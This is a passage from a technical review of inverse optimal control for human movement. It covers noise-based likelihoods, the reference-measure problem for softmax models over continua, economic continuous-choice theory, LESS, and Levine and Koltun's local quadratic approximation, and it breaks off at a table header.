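where the terms with D_i grow with the state. All the ξ, ε, ω and δ are independent standard Gaussian noise. Finally, the person minimizes the average of a quadratic cost,

Σ_t (x_tᵀ Q_t x_t + u_tᵀ R_t u_t).

Since they cannot see x_t, they maintain an estimate x̂_t and send the command u_t = −L_t x̂_t. After each observation they update the estimate:

x̂_{t+1} = A x̂_t + B u_t + K_t (y_t − H x̂_t).

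The filter gain K_t sets how far a surprising observation shifts the estimate. (Schultheis and colleagues also allow for noise in the estimate itself.)

For any candidate cost, the researcher must first find the gains L and K that a person with that cost would use. In the LQG model, each can be calculated without the other. With signal-dependent noise, they depend on each other, because larger commands make the state less certain, and that uncertainty changes which commands are best. Todorov's approximate solution holds the filter gains K fixed while calculating the controller gains L backward from the end of the movement, then holds L fixed while calculating K forward from the start, and repeats. For a final step in one dimension, the formula for L reduces to q/(q + r + 0.01q), the factor from the one-step reach.

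The researcher has to calculate how probable the observed trajectory is for a person with these gains. This would be easy if the researcher could see the person's estimate at each moment, but cameras record only the movement. Earlier positions are evidence about the person's estimate, so the probability of the next state depends on the whole history. Schultheis and colleagues summarize that history as the researcher's probability distribution over the person's current estimate.

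Here is one cycle in one dimension, with invented numbers. Suppose the gains are L = 0.5 and K = 0.25, the command noise is 10%, and the person's observations have a standard deviation of 1. The hand is 10 units from the target. The researcher models the person's estimate of this distance as a Gaussian with mean 10 and standard deviation 1.

The expected command is −5, so the next distance should be about 5. Uncertainty about the person's estimate contributes 0.5² × 1 = 0.25 to the variance of that distance. Command noise contributes 0.01 times the average squared command, or about 0.25 more, so the standard deviation of the next distance is 0.71. The researcher also predicts the person's next estimate, which has mean 5, variance 0.125 and a covariance of −0.125 with the next distance.

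The exact distribution of these two quantities is not Gaussian, because the command noise multiplies an uncertain estimate. Schultheis and colleagues replace it with the Gaussian that has the same means, variances and covariance, a step called moment matching.

Suppose the camera then shows the hand 6 units from the target. The Gaussian for the next distance has a density of 0.21 there, which is the step's contribution to the likelihood. The hand has moved less than expected, which suggests that the person sent a small command because they underestimated the distance. Conditioning on the observed 6 therefore lowers the mean of the researcher's distribution over the person's new estimate from 5 to about 4.75. If L stays the same, the next predicted distance is 6 − 0.5 × 4.75, or about 3.6, compared with 3 for someone who knew the true distance.

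The cycle repeats until the movement ends. Multiplying the densities gives the likelihood of one trajectory, and multiplying across trajectories gives the likelihood of the data set. A numerical optimizer then tries other cost functions, solving for new gains each time, until it finds the one that gives the data the highest likelihood. If the researcher has recorded only noisy positions, the same procedure works with a joint distribution over the true state and the person's estimate of it.

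Schultheis and colleagues checked the moment matching on a simulated reach. They generated 10,000 trajectories and compared them with their approximation using a symmetric version of the KL divergence. The divergence was 0.0016, but it rose to 6.05 when they replaced the signal-dependent noise with constant noise of the same average size. They calculated it using only the mean and variance of the simulated positions at each time step, which are the quantities that moment matching aims to preserve. The check therefore shows that errors in the mean and variance did not build up over the movement, but it would not detect errors in the distribution's shape.

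### Why no integral over trajectories is needed

The sensorimotor model needs no counterpart to the Boltzmann model's Z, because each of its factors is already a probability density. For any cost function, the Gaussian for the next state integrates to one over all possible next states, so the product of the factors integrates to one over all possible trajectories. Each Gaussian has a normalizing constant, but in one dimension this is just its standard deviation times √(2π).

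For example, suppose a hand in the one-step reach starts 10 units from the target and moves by −5.2. If effort and accuracy have equal weight, the model predicts a mean movement of −4.98 with a standard deviation of 0.50, so the density at −5.2 is 0.72. If effort has a tenth of the weight of accuracy, the model predicts a mean of −9.01 with a standard deviation of 0.90, and the density at −5.2 is about 0.00006. We can compare the two weightings directly, without considering any other movement the person might have made.

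Those other movements still matter, but earlier, when the researcher solves for the gains. To know that a person with low effort costs would have moved by about −9, we had to find the best of all possible commands for that cost. This method requires only the best command, whereas Boltzmann inference requires an average over the alternatives. However, the researcher must solve the control problem again for every candidate cost. Schultheis and colleagues report that one evaluation for the simulated reach takes about a second on an ordinary computer, so a search over many unknown weights would be slow.

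The method has no β, and multiplying every cost by the same number changes neither the plan nor the spread. Only the ratios between costs can be inferred. Schultheis and colleagues therefore fix the weight on squared endpoint error at one and estimate, relative to it, the weights on the hand's final velocity, its final force and the effort during the movement.

### Matching averages and spreads

Karg and colleagues use almost the same model of the person but fit it differently. They calculate the mean and covariance of the predicted movement at each moment and compare them with those of the recorded movements, using a score that equals one for a perfect match. They use a grid search to find the best cost weights for the current noise levels, then the best noise levels for those weights, and repeat. Each grid point requires solving the control problem again.

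Schultheis and colleagues mostly take the noise levels as given, because movement scientists often have good models of them, although their likelihood could also be used to estimate noise. Karg and colleagues make the noise levels central to the problem. Their approach is easy to inspect by plotting the predicted and recorded variances side by side. But it discards any information in individual trajectories beyond the averages and covariances at each moment, such as whether a person who was off course early on was still off course later. The researcher also has to decide how to weight mismatches in the mean against mismatches in the variance, whereas a likelihood determines this weighting automatically.

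### Nonlinear arms and random policies

The hand's position is a nonlinear function of the shoulder and elbow angles, so neither of these methods applies directly. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) extends the likelihood to such cases by treating the movement as approximately linear near a reference trajectory.

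A planner has to search for a suitable reference trajectory. It starts from an initial trajectory, approximates the dynamics as linear and the costs as quadratic around it, finds the best control law, simulates the result, and repeats the process around the new trajectory. The researcher can skip this search because the person's trajectory has already been recorded. Straub and colleagues linearize around that recording, so one backward pass gives the controller and one forward pass gives the filter. The linearization also requires the person's commands, which were not measured, so they estimate the commands that would best reproduce the recorded states without noise. They use these estimates only for the linearization and still treat the commands as unknown in the likelihood.

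The extension also allows the person's policy to be random, using the Gaussian form of the causal-entropy policy. The predicted covariance of the next state and the person's next estimate is then a sum of four terms:

uncertainty about the current estimate + motor noise + sensory noise + random choice.

In the one-step reach with q = r = β = 1 and 10% command noise, choice and motor noise together give the movement a standard deviation of 0.71 at a distance of 10 and 2.05 at a distance of 40. The variance is a constant plus a part that grows with the square of the distance. Choice noise contributes almost only to the constant and motor noise mostly to the growing part, so measuring at several distances would help to separate them. However, motor noise of constant size would also add to the constant, and distinguishing it from choice noise requires changing the stakes.

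Straub and colleagues' model can therefore include both accounts, but their tests do not estimate how much each contributes. The unknowns in those tests are two cost weights, the motor noise, and the sensory noise, with no separate precision for choice.

### Costs that are not quadratic

In many laboratory tasks, each trial consists of one continuous response, such as sliding a puck to a target or reproducing a duration. The dynamics are trivial, but the cost may not be quadratic, and the noise may not be Gaussian. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, model the person as a Bayesian actor. The actor receives a noisy measurement m of some quantity s, combines it with prior expectations, and chooses the intended response a with the lowest expected cost:

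a* = the a that minimizes ∫∫ ℓ(r, s) p(r|a) p(s|m) dr ds.

Here r is the response after motor noise perturbs a, and ℓ is the cost. These integrals range over the errors the person might make in a single response, which is a much smaller space than the space of trajectories.

In their main example, the noise multiplies the response, so r = a exp(σε). If the actor knows s exactly and the loss is the squared error, the best choice is a* = s exp(−1.5σ²). For σ = 0.1, the actor aims 1.5% short, and the average response is 1% short. The planner in the one-step reach would also fall 1% short if there were no penalty on effort.

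For most other costs, no such formula exists, and a computer has to search for a* numerically. Estimating a person's parameters requires many thousands of these searches. Straub, Niehues and colleagues avoid them by training a small neural network that takes the parameters and a measurement as input and outputs an approximately optimal response. The network trains directly on the actor's own expected cost, averaged over simulated errors, so it doesn't need optimal responses computed in advance. Training takes about ten minutes. The network then replaces the search inside a statistical model of the person, and drawing 20,000 samples of the parameters for a typical set of 60 trials takes about ten seconds. These samples show a range of plausible costs, noise levels and prior expectations instead of a single best estimate. The range is useful when the same behavior has several possible explanations.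 For example, a person might respond short either to save effort or because they expect short distances.

### What the researcher has to know

Noise-based methods avoid the integral over trajectories but require a detailed model of the person. Researchers need to know how commands change the state, at least up to a few unknown parameters. They also need to decide where noise enters and how it grows, though they can estimate its exact size. Decades of experiments help with both for arm movements in a laboratory.

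The control problem also has to be solvable for each candidate cost function. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues acknowledge that their inverse method probably cannot handle a problem that their planner cannot solve. They expect inaccurate results when a person's belief has several peaks, for instance when someone thinks an object could be in either of two places. Better planners would let the method handle more problems. *An approximate stochastic optimal control framework to simulate nonlinear neuro-musculoskeletal models* handles nonlinear muscles and joints with both kinds of noise by restricting the controller to planned muscle activity plus linear feedback. But it predicts movements from a known task, and inference would require running it again for every candidate cost function.

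A more basic difficulty is that motor noise can shift a path by a centimeter or two, but it does not turn a wide detour into a close pass. In the earlier example with the cup and the laptop, the person went wide around the laptop three times and close beside it once. If they always planned the best route and saw the scene accurately, they would take the same route every time.

A defender of the second account can attribute the variability to the senses. Suppose the person misjudges how near the laptop is, which adds a Gaussian error to the perceived difference in cost between the two routes. With a laptop weight of 1, the wide route is better by 0.5. An error with a standard deviation of 0.74 would make it look better 75% of the time, which matches the three wide routes out of four. If the person instead misjudged the cost of each route separately, with errors from a skewed distribution called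 the Gumbel, the choice probabilities would follow the Boltzmann formula exactly. For a choice between a few separate routes, we therefore cannot tell from the probabilities alone whether the person chose at random or chose the best route from a noisy impression. To tell these apart, we would need to change something that affects only one of them, such as how clearly the person can see the laptop.

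## Whether a softmax over a continuum has one definite meaning

Suppose a person reaches for a cup 1 m away and doesn't mind how long the reach takes, provided it lasts between 0.5 and 2 seconds. Every duration in that range has the same reward, so a softmax over durations spreads its probability evenly across the range. Durations below one second make up a third of the range, so the model predicts a 1/3 chance of finishing within a second.

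We could equally well describe each reach by its average speed, which lies between 0.5 and 2 m/s. All speeds also have the same cost, so a softmax over speed is uniform. Finishing within a second means averaging more than 1 m/s, which covers two thirds of the range. The person, the costs and the possible movements are the same as before, but the predicted chance is now 2/3. (A softmax over the logarithm of duration gives 1/2.) Adjusting β does not change these predictions, because the costs are all equal.

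The two predictions differ in their reference measure, the weight that each region gets before costs enter. If this measure has density m, the full Boltzmann model is

p(ξ) = m(ξ) exp(−β C(ξ)) / Z, where Z = ∫ m(ξ′) exp(−β C(ξ′)) dξ′.

A modeler who leaves out m has assumed that it is constant in whatever coordinates they are using.

The assumption changes what an observer infers. Suppose a person's recorded durations are spread evenly between 0.5 and 2 seconds. An observer who uses a softmax over durations concludes that the person is indifferent. The same data have a density over speed v proportional to 1/v², so an observer who uses a softmax over speeds infers a cost with βC = 2 log v. This second observer concludes that the person dislikes speed, with a cost 2.8/β higher at 2 m/s than at 0.5 m/s.

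Maximizing entropy does not give a softmax over a continuum one definite meaning, because the entropy of a density also depends on the coordinates. The uniform density has the highest entropy among densities over durations, but a different distribution does among densities over speeds. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a 2026 textbook, still presents the exponential as the trajectory distribution with the highest entropy. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the reference distribution q explicit by minimizing the KL divergence from it. In the standard method, q contains only the randomness of the environment, and Lin and colleagues weight their trajectories in the same way. Neither choice of q determines how to weight the commands themselves, so when commands are continuous, the measure over them still has to be chosen.

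### Changing coordinates

If y describes the same movements as x, and each x corresponds to exactly one y, then

p(y) = p(x) × |det(∂x/∂y)|.

The determinant is the factor by which a small region grows or shrinks when we translate it from y to x. A softmax that weights x evenly therefore becomes, in terms of y,

p(y) ∝ exp(−β [C − (1/β) log |det(∂x/∂y)|]).

Defining the softmax over coordinates x instead of y has the same effect as adding a term to the cost. This term depends on the Jacobian determinant of the change of variables. A change of units, such as from degrees to radians, has a constant determinant, which cancels when the distribution is normalized. Changing from speed to duration T over a fixed distance gives a determinant proportional to 1/T², so a softmax over speed favors short durations more than a softmax over duration does.

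The extra term matters less for people who choose precisely, because it is divided by β. Suppose someone prefers a duration of one second, with a quadratic cost that gives a standard deviation of 0.25 seconds under a softmax over durations. A softmax over speeds with the same cost moves the most likely duration to 0.85 seconds. If the standard deviation is 0.1 seconds instead, the most likely duration moves only to 0.98 seconds. The extra term has the most effect in directions that the cost hardly constrains, and a movement of many joints has many such directions.

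For an arm that moves in a plane, with an upper arm and a forearm each 0.3 m long and an elbow that bends only one way, the Jacobian determinant of the map from joint angles to hand positions is 0.09 × sin(elbow angle), where an angle of zero means a straight arm. Weighting joint angles evenly therefore gives hand positions a density proportional to 1/sin(elbow angle). With equal costs, a square centimeter of hand positions with the elbow at 10 degrees is 5.8 times as probable as one with the elbow at 90 degrees. For a trajectory described at 20 moments, these factors multiply, so a narrow tube of nearly stretched trajectories gets about 10^15 times the weight of a tube of the same width, in hand positions, around trajectories with a right-angled elbow. Compared with a softmax over hand positions, a softmax over joint angles thus contains a preference for stretched arms that no one would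 propose as a cost.

An arm with seven joints can usually put its hand in a given position with many different combinations of joint angles. A softmax over joint angles therefore also favors hand positions that more combinations can reach.

The same issue arises in choosing between commands and states. Levine and Koltun apply the softmax to sequences of actions, with dynamics that determine the resulting states. If each command u moves the hand by u, a softmax over states gives the same result. But the torque an arm needs for a given acceleration depends on its inertia, which changes with posture. Weighting torques evenly multiplies the density of accelerations by the determinant of the arm's inertia matrix at every time step, so trajectories through high-inertia postures get more weight. One good reason to prefer commands is that when the state includes both position and velocity, almost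 every arbitrary sequence of states is physically impossible, whereas any sequence of torques within the muscles' limits produces some movement.

Models based on motor noise do not have this ambiguity. They specify, in physical units, how much a command of a given size scatters, and the chance of finishing within a second is the same whether that scatter is expressed in speeds or durations. The modeler can still get the noise wrong, but experiments can measure it.

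### When the normalizing constant is infinite

In the reach shared by two joints, only a small effort cost limits how far the joints move in opposite directions. At β = 1, the standard deviation of this opposing movement is 5, and dividing the effort weight by 100 raises it to 50. With no effort cost, exp(−cost) stays the same however far the joints move apart, so its integral is infinite and the model does not define a probability distribution.

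As the effort weight approaches zero, Z grows without limit, so the likelihood of any demonstration approaches zero. An observer using this model could therefore never conclude that a person is indifferent to effort, whatever the person did.

Real joints have limits, and imposing them makes Z finite, but the predictions then depend on where the limits are. Raising the indifferent person's maximum duration from 2 to 10 seconds lowers the chance of finishing within a second from 33% to 5% under a softmax over durations, but only from 67% to 53% under a softmax over speeds. With no upper limit on duration, even whether the distribution exists depends on the coordinates. The softmax over durations has an infinite Z, while the one over speeds is still defined and gives 50%, because the speeds run from 0 to 2 m/s.

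Using a probability distribution as the reference measure removes the problem when costs are nonnegative. Each exp(−βC) is then at most one, so their average, Z, is also at most one.

### Paths in continuous time

Treating a trajectory as a continuous path would avoid arbitrary time steps, but there is no uniform measure on continuous paths. Consider the tube of one-dimensional paths that stay within 10 cm of a given reaching movement. It contains infinitely many separate tubes with a 5 cm radius, each around a path that swings from side to side at different moments. A uniform measure would have to give all the narrow tubes the same weight, so the wide tube's weight would be either zero or infinite. On a time grid, the problem grows as time points are added. A 5 cm tube has about one millionth of the volume of a 10 cm tube around the same path when positions are checked at 20 moments, and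 about 10^−30 of it at 100 moments.

Path-integral methods therefore start from a random process, usually Brownian motion, in which the position moves by small independent Gaussian steps. They multiply the probability of each path by exp(−βC), and Z is the average of exp(−βC) over the process's paths, which has a definite value in continuous time.

The Brownian part cannot be read as a separate effort penalty in continuous time. On a time grid with steps of length Δ, the density of a Brownian path contains the factor exp(−Σ (step)² / (2σ²Δ)), which looks like a penalty on squared speed. Each term in the sum averages one half, so the total penalty is about 10 for 20 steps and 500 for 1,000 steps. As Δ goes to zero, it becomes infinite for almost every path that the process produces. In that limit, only the product of this factor and the uniform measure it multiplies has a meaning.

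Brownian motion is also a poor default for an arm, since a Brownian path has no velocity at any moment. In *Approximately Optimal Continuous-Time Motion Planning and Control via Probabilistic Inference*, Mukadam, Cheng and colleagues (2017) plan robot movements with a more flexible family of Gaussian processes. Brownian motion drives hidden variables, such as higher derivatives of the control signal, and the resulting weighting favors smooth signals. They note that the weighting can apply to trajectories the process could not generate, and they use it to measure distance from a preferred trajectory.

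The choice of process has observable consequences. If the hand's position follows Brownian motion, doubling the duration multiplies the standard deviation of its final position by about 1.4. If its velocity follows Brownian motion instead, starting from a known value, the factor is about 2.8. A modeler working in continuous time must therefore state an assumption about default movement that would be implicit on a grid.

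### How economists extended logit choice

Economists faced the same problem when they modeled where people live, work and shop. Their standard model of discrete choice, the logit, has the Boltzmann form. As with the misjudged routes past the laptop, the logit follows if the person chooses the option with the highest sum of utility (here, −βC) and Gumbel noise drawn independently for each option.

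This recipe fails if we attach independent noise to every point of a continuum. The highest of n independent Gumbel terms grows like log n, so it is typically around 7 for a thousand options and 14 for a million. With infinitely many options there is no highest total, and the person has no best choice. Malmberg and Hössjer (2012), in *Argmax over Continuous Indices of Random Variables*, show that the location of the best option can still settle down while its utility grows. They use exponential noise with mean s, add more and more options, and find that the density of the chosen location x approaches

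λ(x) exp(m(x)/s), divided by its integral,

where m(x) is here the utility without noise and λ(x) is the density of the options. The limit still depends on how the options fill the space. Options that fill the range of durations evenly lead to 1/3 for the reach to the cup, and options that fill the range of speeds evenly lead to 2/3.

In one of their simulations, a commuter receives 1,000 job offers spread evenly over a disc with a radius of 100, and each unit of travel reduces an offer's value by 0.05. The probability of choosing a job, per unit of area, is highest right next to the commuter's home, but there is more area farther out, so the most common commuting distance is 20.

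Ben-Akiva and Watanatada proposed a continuous logit for spatial choice in 1981. Rich explains it in *Modelling modal-split and trip length in a simultaneously discrete-continuous setting* and applies it to 1,008 trips in the Danish city of Aarhus. A discrete model divides the city into zones. Shrinking the zones turns the sum over destinations into an integral, weighted by the density of attractions such as shops. When Rich switches from map coordinates to distance and direction, the integral gains a factor equal to the distance because, as in the commuter example, rings of equal width cover more area farther out. With an even density of attractions, this factor doubles the predicted average trip length.

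The limit of shrinking zones gives a formula but leaves open what a person choosing from a continuum is maximizing. Cosslett in 1988, and Resnick and Roy (1991) in *Random USC Functions, Max-Stable Processes and Continuous Choice*, instead modeled utility as a random function over the whole continuum. They required this function to be upper semicontinuous, so that some option attains the highest utility on any closed and bounded set. They also assumed it is max-stable, meaning that the pointwise maximum of several independent copies has the same kind of distribution as one copy.

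Dagsvik (1993), in *Discrete and continuous choice, max-stable processes and independence from irrelevant attributes*, a working paper that became an article in *Econometrica* in 1994, derives such a model from assumptions about behavior. Options appear at random locations t, each with a random bonus ε. They form a Poisson process, in which separate regions contain independent numbers of options, and the expected number of options near t and ε is

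μ G(dt) e^(−ε) dε.

G is the distribution of locations, and μ scales the expected number of options above any given bonus. Infinitely many options have very low bonuses, but only a few have high ones. If μ = 1, we expect about 20 options with bonuses above −3, one above 0 and about 0.05 above 3.

Now suppose an option's total utility is u(t) + ε. The expected number of options in a region B with a total above c is μ e^(−c) ∫_B exp(u) dG, and the chance that there are none is the exponential of minus that number. The highest total in B therefore has a Gumbel distribution. Its location is the log of μ ∫_B exp(u) dG, and separate regions have independent highest totals. Comparing B with the rest of the space gives

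P(best option lies in B) = ∫_B exp(u) dG / ∫ exp(u) dG.

When u = −βC, this is the Boltzmann model with reference measure G, and μ cancels. The lower integral must be finite, because otherwise the utilities are unbounded and there is no best option.

Dagsvik also proves that, for utilities of this additive form, the exponential distribution of bonuses is the only one that satisfies a continuous version of Luce's choice axiom. The axiom does not determine G. In machine learning, *A* Sampling* (2014) and *A Poisson process model for Monte Carlo* (2016) use the same construction, called a Gumbel process, to sample from continuous distributions. This process is also defined relative to a measure that the user supplies.

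The choice distribution also depends on the tails of the noise. Malmberg and Hössjer show that with bounded noise and many options, the person chooses only among the options with the highest utility. With heavy-tailed noise, such as Pareto noise, the chosen location follows the density of the options, and differences in utility have no effect. Exponential noise lies on the boundary between these cases. Gaussian noise meets their informal criterion for light tails, so a person who compared more and more movements with independent Gaussian errors would approach perfect choice instead of a softmax.

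In economics, G often describes something in the world. In Dagsvik's model of labor supply, it is the share of available jobs with each combination of hours and wages. For housing, he suggests estimating it from statistics on existing houses. The share of available reaches that last between 0.5 and 1 second is much less clearly defined. Dagsvik's second interpretation suits movement better. It treats the options as whatever the person happens to consider on a given occasion, but there are no official statistics on those.

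### Measuring the default

On the information-cost account, the reference measure is a person's default behavior, so researchers could try to observe it. Using the observed behavior as the reference measure would remove the dependence on coordinates. If a person finishes a third of their default reaches within a second, that fraction is the same whether we record durations or speeds.

*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* identifies relative-entropy inverse reinforcement learning as a method of this kind. It has the same form as the maximum-entropy method, except that its reference distribution includes the action probabilities of a baseline policy. The two methods can therefore infer different costs from the same demonstrations.

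The researcher has to decide which behavior is the default, and this is difficult. People already avoid effort in their ordinary reaches. If a researcher uses those reaches as the reference, the fitted cost covers only what the new task adds, and it may give effort no weight at all. That could be adequate for predicting the person's next movement in the same setting. It would be misleading if a robot with a different arm used the fitted cost to plan, as though it covered everything the person wants. Estimating the default from the demonstrations themselves creates a worse problem, because a default equal to the observed behavior fits perfectly with zero cost.

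### Finite sets and pairs

Perhaps people never choose from a continuum. Dagsvik argues that people can only deal with a finite number of alternatives, so he assumes they discard options below some threshold of acceptability, which leaves a finite set on every occasion. If we knew that set, the softmax would use an ordinary sum and would not depend on coordinates. But we do not see which reaches a person considered, and when we average over the possible sets, the choice probabilities depend on G again. Robotics researchers who replace the integral with a list of candidate trajectories also choose a measure, through how densely the list covers each region.

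Comparisons between pairs offer a better escape. If a researcher shows a person two movements and asks which they prefer, the Boltzmann model gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(C_B − C_A))).

If the person facing the laptop is offered only the wide and close routes, with costs of 2.0 and 2.5, they choose the wide one 62% of the time at β = 1. Calculating this probability requires no integral or reference measure, and the result doesn't depend on how many other routes exist.

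This works because the researcher fixed the options. When we compare two movements that a person made spontaneously, Z cancels from the ratio of their densities but m does not. For the indifferent person, a softmax over durations gives 0.5 and 2 seconds the same density per second, while a softmax over speeds gives 0.5 seconds 16 times the density of 2 seconds. Answers about pairs are also judgments rather than movements. Researchers can infer costs from them, but the β that fits a person's comparisons of two videos may not fit their arm movements, and predicting free movement from those costs would still require a measure.

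### Dividing by the number of similar options

In *LESS is More*, Bobu and colleagues object to the Boltzmann model because it counts near-duplicates separately. If one route goes left and three similar routes go right, all equally good, the model gives each route a probability of 1/4. Their alternative, LESS, gives the left route 1/2 and each right route 1/6 if it treats the three right routes as the same.

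The idea comes from an economic model in which a person first chooses an attribute and then an option that has it. For trajectories, Bobu and colleagues use the features Φ as the attributes and soften the requirement that they match exactly:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(−βC(ξ)) / ∫ s(Φ(ξ), Φ(ξ′)) dξ′.

The similarity s is highest when two trajectories have the same features and falls off like a Gaussian as the features move apart. The integral measures how crowded the region around Φ(ξ) is. An automatic procedure chooses the Gaussian width that best describes the density of a sample of trajectories.

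They tested the model in an online study with 77 participants, after excluding three who failed an attention check. Forty chose between one left and one right route around an obstacle on a grid, and 47.5% went left. The other 37 saw the same routes plus two similar ones on the right, and 41% went left. Based on the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. The 41% result differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction (p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (p = 0.4).

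These tests treated the first group's 47.5% as exact, although it came from only 40 people. If we compare the odds of going left in the two groups and allow for sampling error in both, the p-value for the Boltzmann prediction rises to about 0.08. The result points toward LESS but does not rule out the Boltzmann prediction. Participants also picked from a few routes on a screen and did not move along them, so the study is evidence about how people treat near-duplicates among discrete options, and only indirect evidence about how they spread their movements over a continuum.

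LESS still requires a measure over a continuum, but it uses a different one. Bobu and colleagues explain that dividing by the density of similar trajectories makes the weighted density of features roughly uniform. The result then depends much less on how the modeler parameterizes trajectories and more on how they define the features. If duration is the only feature and the similarity function is narrow, LESS gives the indifferent person about a 1/3 chance of finishing within a second. If the only feature is average speed instead, the chance is about 2/3.

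The choice between the two models also affects inference. When Bobu and colleagues simulated demonstrations on a grid, each model was better than the other at recovering the costs from demonstrations it had generated. Under the Boltzmann model, a demonstration in a crowded region of feature space is weak evidence about the costs because Z includes many good alternatives to it, while one in a sparse region is strong evidence. Whether an observer should treat them so differently depends on whether crowding affects what people do.

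### What evidence could fix a measure

Dagsvik proves that when noise dominates utility, choices follow G. In principle, then, an experimenter could find the measure by removing every reason to prefer one movement over another. They cannot switch off effort, but they can vary the rewards and penalties they control. Suppose the task cost is C in one condition and 2C in another, while β and m stay the same. Then

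p₁ ∝ m exp(−βC) and p₂ ∝ m exp(−2βC), so m ∝ p₁² / p₂.

The resulting m would include the person's ordinary reluctance to exert effort, which the experimenter did not double. A third condition with a cost of 3C would test whether the same m still fits. It probably would not if β changed with the stakes or if much of the scatter came from motor noise.

An experimenter can also test whether any fixed measure could work. Under the Boltzmann model, removing some options leaves the odds between the remaining ones unchanged. If the experimenter shortens the time limit for the reach from 2 seconds to 1.5, the ratio of reaches lasting 0.5–0.75 seconds to those lasting 0.75–1 second should stay the same. A reliable change in this ratio would count against every choice of m, provided the new limit did not also alter the costs, for example by making people feel hurried. LESS allows such odds to change.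 In the online study's setup, it predicts that removing two of the three right routes triples the odds of taking the third over the left route.

Researchers could also repeat the LESS study with real movements. Suppose people can reach through either of two equally good gaps, each 20 cm wide, and the experimenter widens the right gap to 40 cm. A softmax that weights hand positions evenly predicts that the share going right rises from 1/2 to 2/3. LESS predicts almost no change if its features don't depend on where in the gap the hand passes. The experimenter would have to make both gaps wide enough that people rarely touch the edges, since someone with an unsteady hand has good reason to prefer a wider gap even if their choices are not random.

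## Whether a local quadratic approximation can replace the integral

Even after a modeler has chosen a reference measure, the integral for Z still runs over every possible movement. Levine and Koltun avoid this by considering only movements close to the one the person made. Their softmax is over action sequences u. If r(u) is the total reward of a sequence, with β absorbed into the weights, then

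p(u) = exp(r(u)) / ∫ exp(r(ũ)) dũ.

They replace r(ũ) in the integral with its second-order expansion around the demonstration. Writing δ = ũ − u,

r(ũ) ≈ r(u) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the reward at the demonstration. Because rewards are negative costs, a good demonstration now lies near a peak, where the curvatures are negative. Completing the square gives

gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ = ½ (δ + H⁻¹g)ᵀ H (δ + H⁻¹g) − ½ gᵀH⁻¹g.

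The first part integrates as a Gaussian, so for d action values

∫ exp(r(ũ)) dũ ≈ exp(r(u) − ½ gᵀH⁻¹g) × (2π)^(d/2) × |−H|^(−1/2).

When we divide exp(r(u)) by this, r(u) cancels, and the log-likelihood is

½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (d/2) log 2π.

The first term is minus the reward the person could still have gained by moving to the peak of the fitted quadratic, so it is never positive. In one dimension, with a slope of 2 and a curvature of −4, the peak is 0.5 away and the reward there is 0.5 higher, so the term is −0.5. The second term favors reward functions under which small deviations would have sharply reduced the reward. The third term is the same for all weights.

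The first two terms together set the scale of the reward. Multiplying every weight by s changes the missed gain from G to sG and raises the second term by (d/2) log s, so the best scale is s = d/(2G). For the arm trajectory with 140 numbers and a missed gain of 7, the best scale is 10, which raises the missed gain to 70, or half a unit per number. If some weights make the demonstration exactly optimal, G is zero and the likelihood grows without limit as s increases.

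A standard Laplace approximation expands around the reward's maximum, and finding that maximum means solving the control problem again for every candidate reward. Expanding around the demonstration avoids this, because the demonstration doesn't change with the reward. The features' gradients and Hessians there need computing only once, and if the reward is a weighted sum of features, its gradient g and Hessian H are weighted sums of those gradients and Hessians.

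### Keeping the computation linear in length

Solving for H⁻¹g is the slowest step. For a general H, the time it takes grows with the cube of the number of actions, so doubling the length of a movement multiplies the time by eight. Levine and Koltun consider this feasible for movements of moderate length, but they also give a faster method.

An action affects the reward directly, through effort, and indirectly, through all later states. Let J hold the derivatives of the states with respect to the actions. The gradient is then

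g = (slope in the actions) + J × (slope in the states),

and the Hessian has three parts: the curvature in the actions, the curvature in the states carried through J, and a part that arises because the states respond nonlinearly to the actions. Only the third part lacks a convenient structure. Leaving it out amounts to linearizing the dynamics around the demonstration. The other two involve only rewards at single time steps and the effect of each state on the next, so two passes along the trajectory are enough to solve for H⁻¹g and find the determinant. Doubling the length then only doubles the work. The exact recursion for linear-quadratic problems leads to an equivalent algorithm.

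Linearizing the dynamics omits a term, the reward's gradient with respect to the states multiplied by the curvature of the dynamics. This term is small if the dynamics are nearly linear near the demonstration, or if the person has reached states where the reward is nearly flat. In Levine and Koltun's tests, the versions with and without linearization gave similar results.

### Demonstrations that start in a valley

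With poorly chosen initial weights, the reward may curve upward at the demonstration. The fitted quadratic then has no maximum, its Gaussian integral is infinite, and log|−H| may be undefined, so an optimizer starting from those weights could not evaluate the likelihood.

Levine and Koltun add a temporary feature with zero slope and a curvature of −1 in every direction. They double its weight until the reward curves downward in every direction (−H is positive definite) for all demonstrations. For example, if the largest upward curvature is 3, weights of 1 and 2 are too small, but a weight of 4 gives a net curvature of −1 in that direction.

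The temporary feature's weight must reach zero by the end, because the feature has nothing to do with what the person wants. Removing the feature too fast makes the calculation unstable, so Levine and Koltun solve a series of problems with an adjustable penalty on its weight. As the weight falls to zero, the real features have to make the demonstration a peak without the temporary one.

### What the 2012 experiments tested

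In the first experiment, a simulated expert took continuous steps across a plane. The reward had a peak in the center, four pits around it, and a penalty on squared step size. The learner received the step penalty and 25 bump-shaped features on a grid. To judge each learned reward, Levine and Koltun planned globally optimal paths for it from 32 new starting points and measured how much true reward those paths lost.

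They compared globally optimal demonstrations with ones that an optimizer had improved only locally from a random start. Their method converged to the correct behavior in both cases. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on a grid did not converge when the demonstrations were only locally optimal, however many there were. The coarse grid also hurt its performance.

The second set of experiments used simulated planar arms. As Levine and Koltun added links, their method's running time grew moderately and the learned rewards hardly got worse. The grid method was impractical beyond two links. They also tested a variant that replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a flexible function fitted to feature values. On a two-link arm, only this variant could learn the reward when the features gave only the position of the arm's tip.

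The third experiment used human demonstrations from a driving simulator with continuous steering, gas and brakes. The Gaussian-process variant used sixteen 13-second demonstrations to learn rewards for an aggressive driver who cut off other cars, an evasive one who drove fast but kept clear of them, and a tailgater. Levine and Koltun compared the resulting driving with held-out human demonstrations. The times in the table are for driving within two car lengths of another car.

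| Style | Driver | Average speed (km/h) | Time behind (s) | Time in front (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
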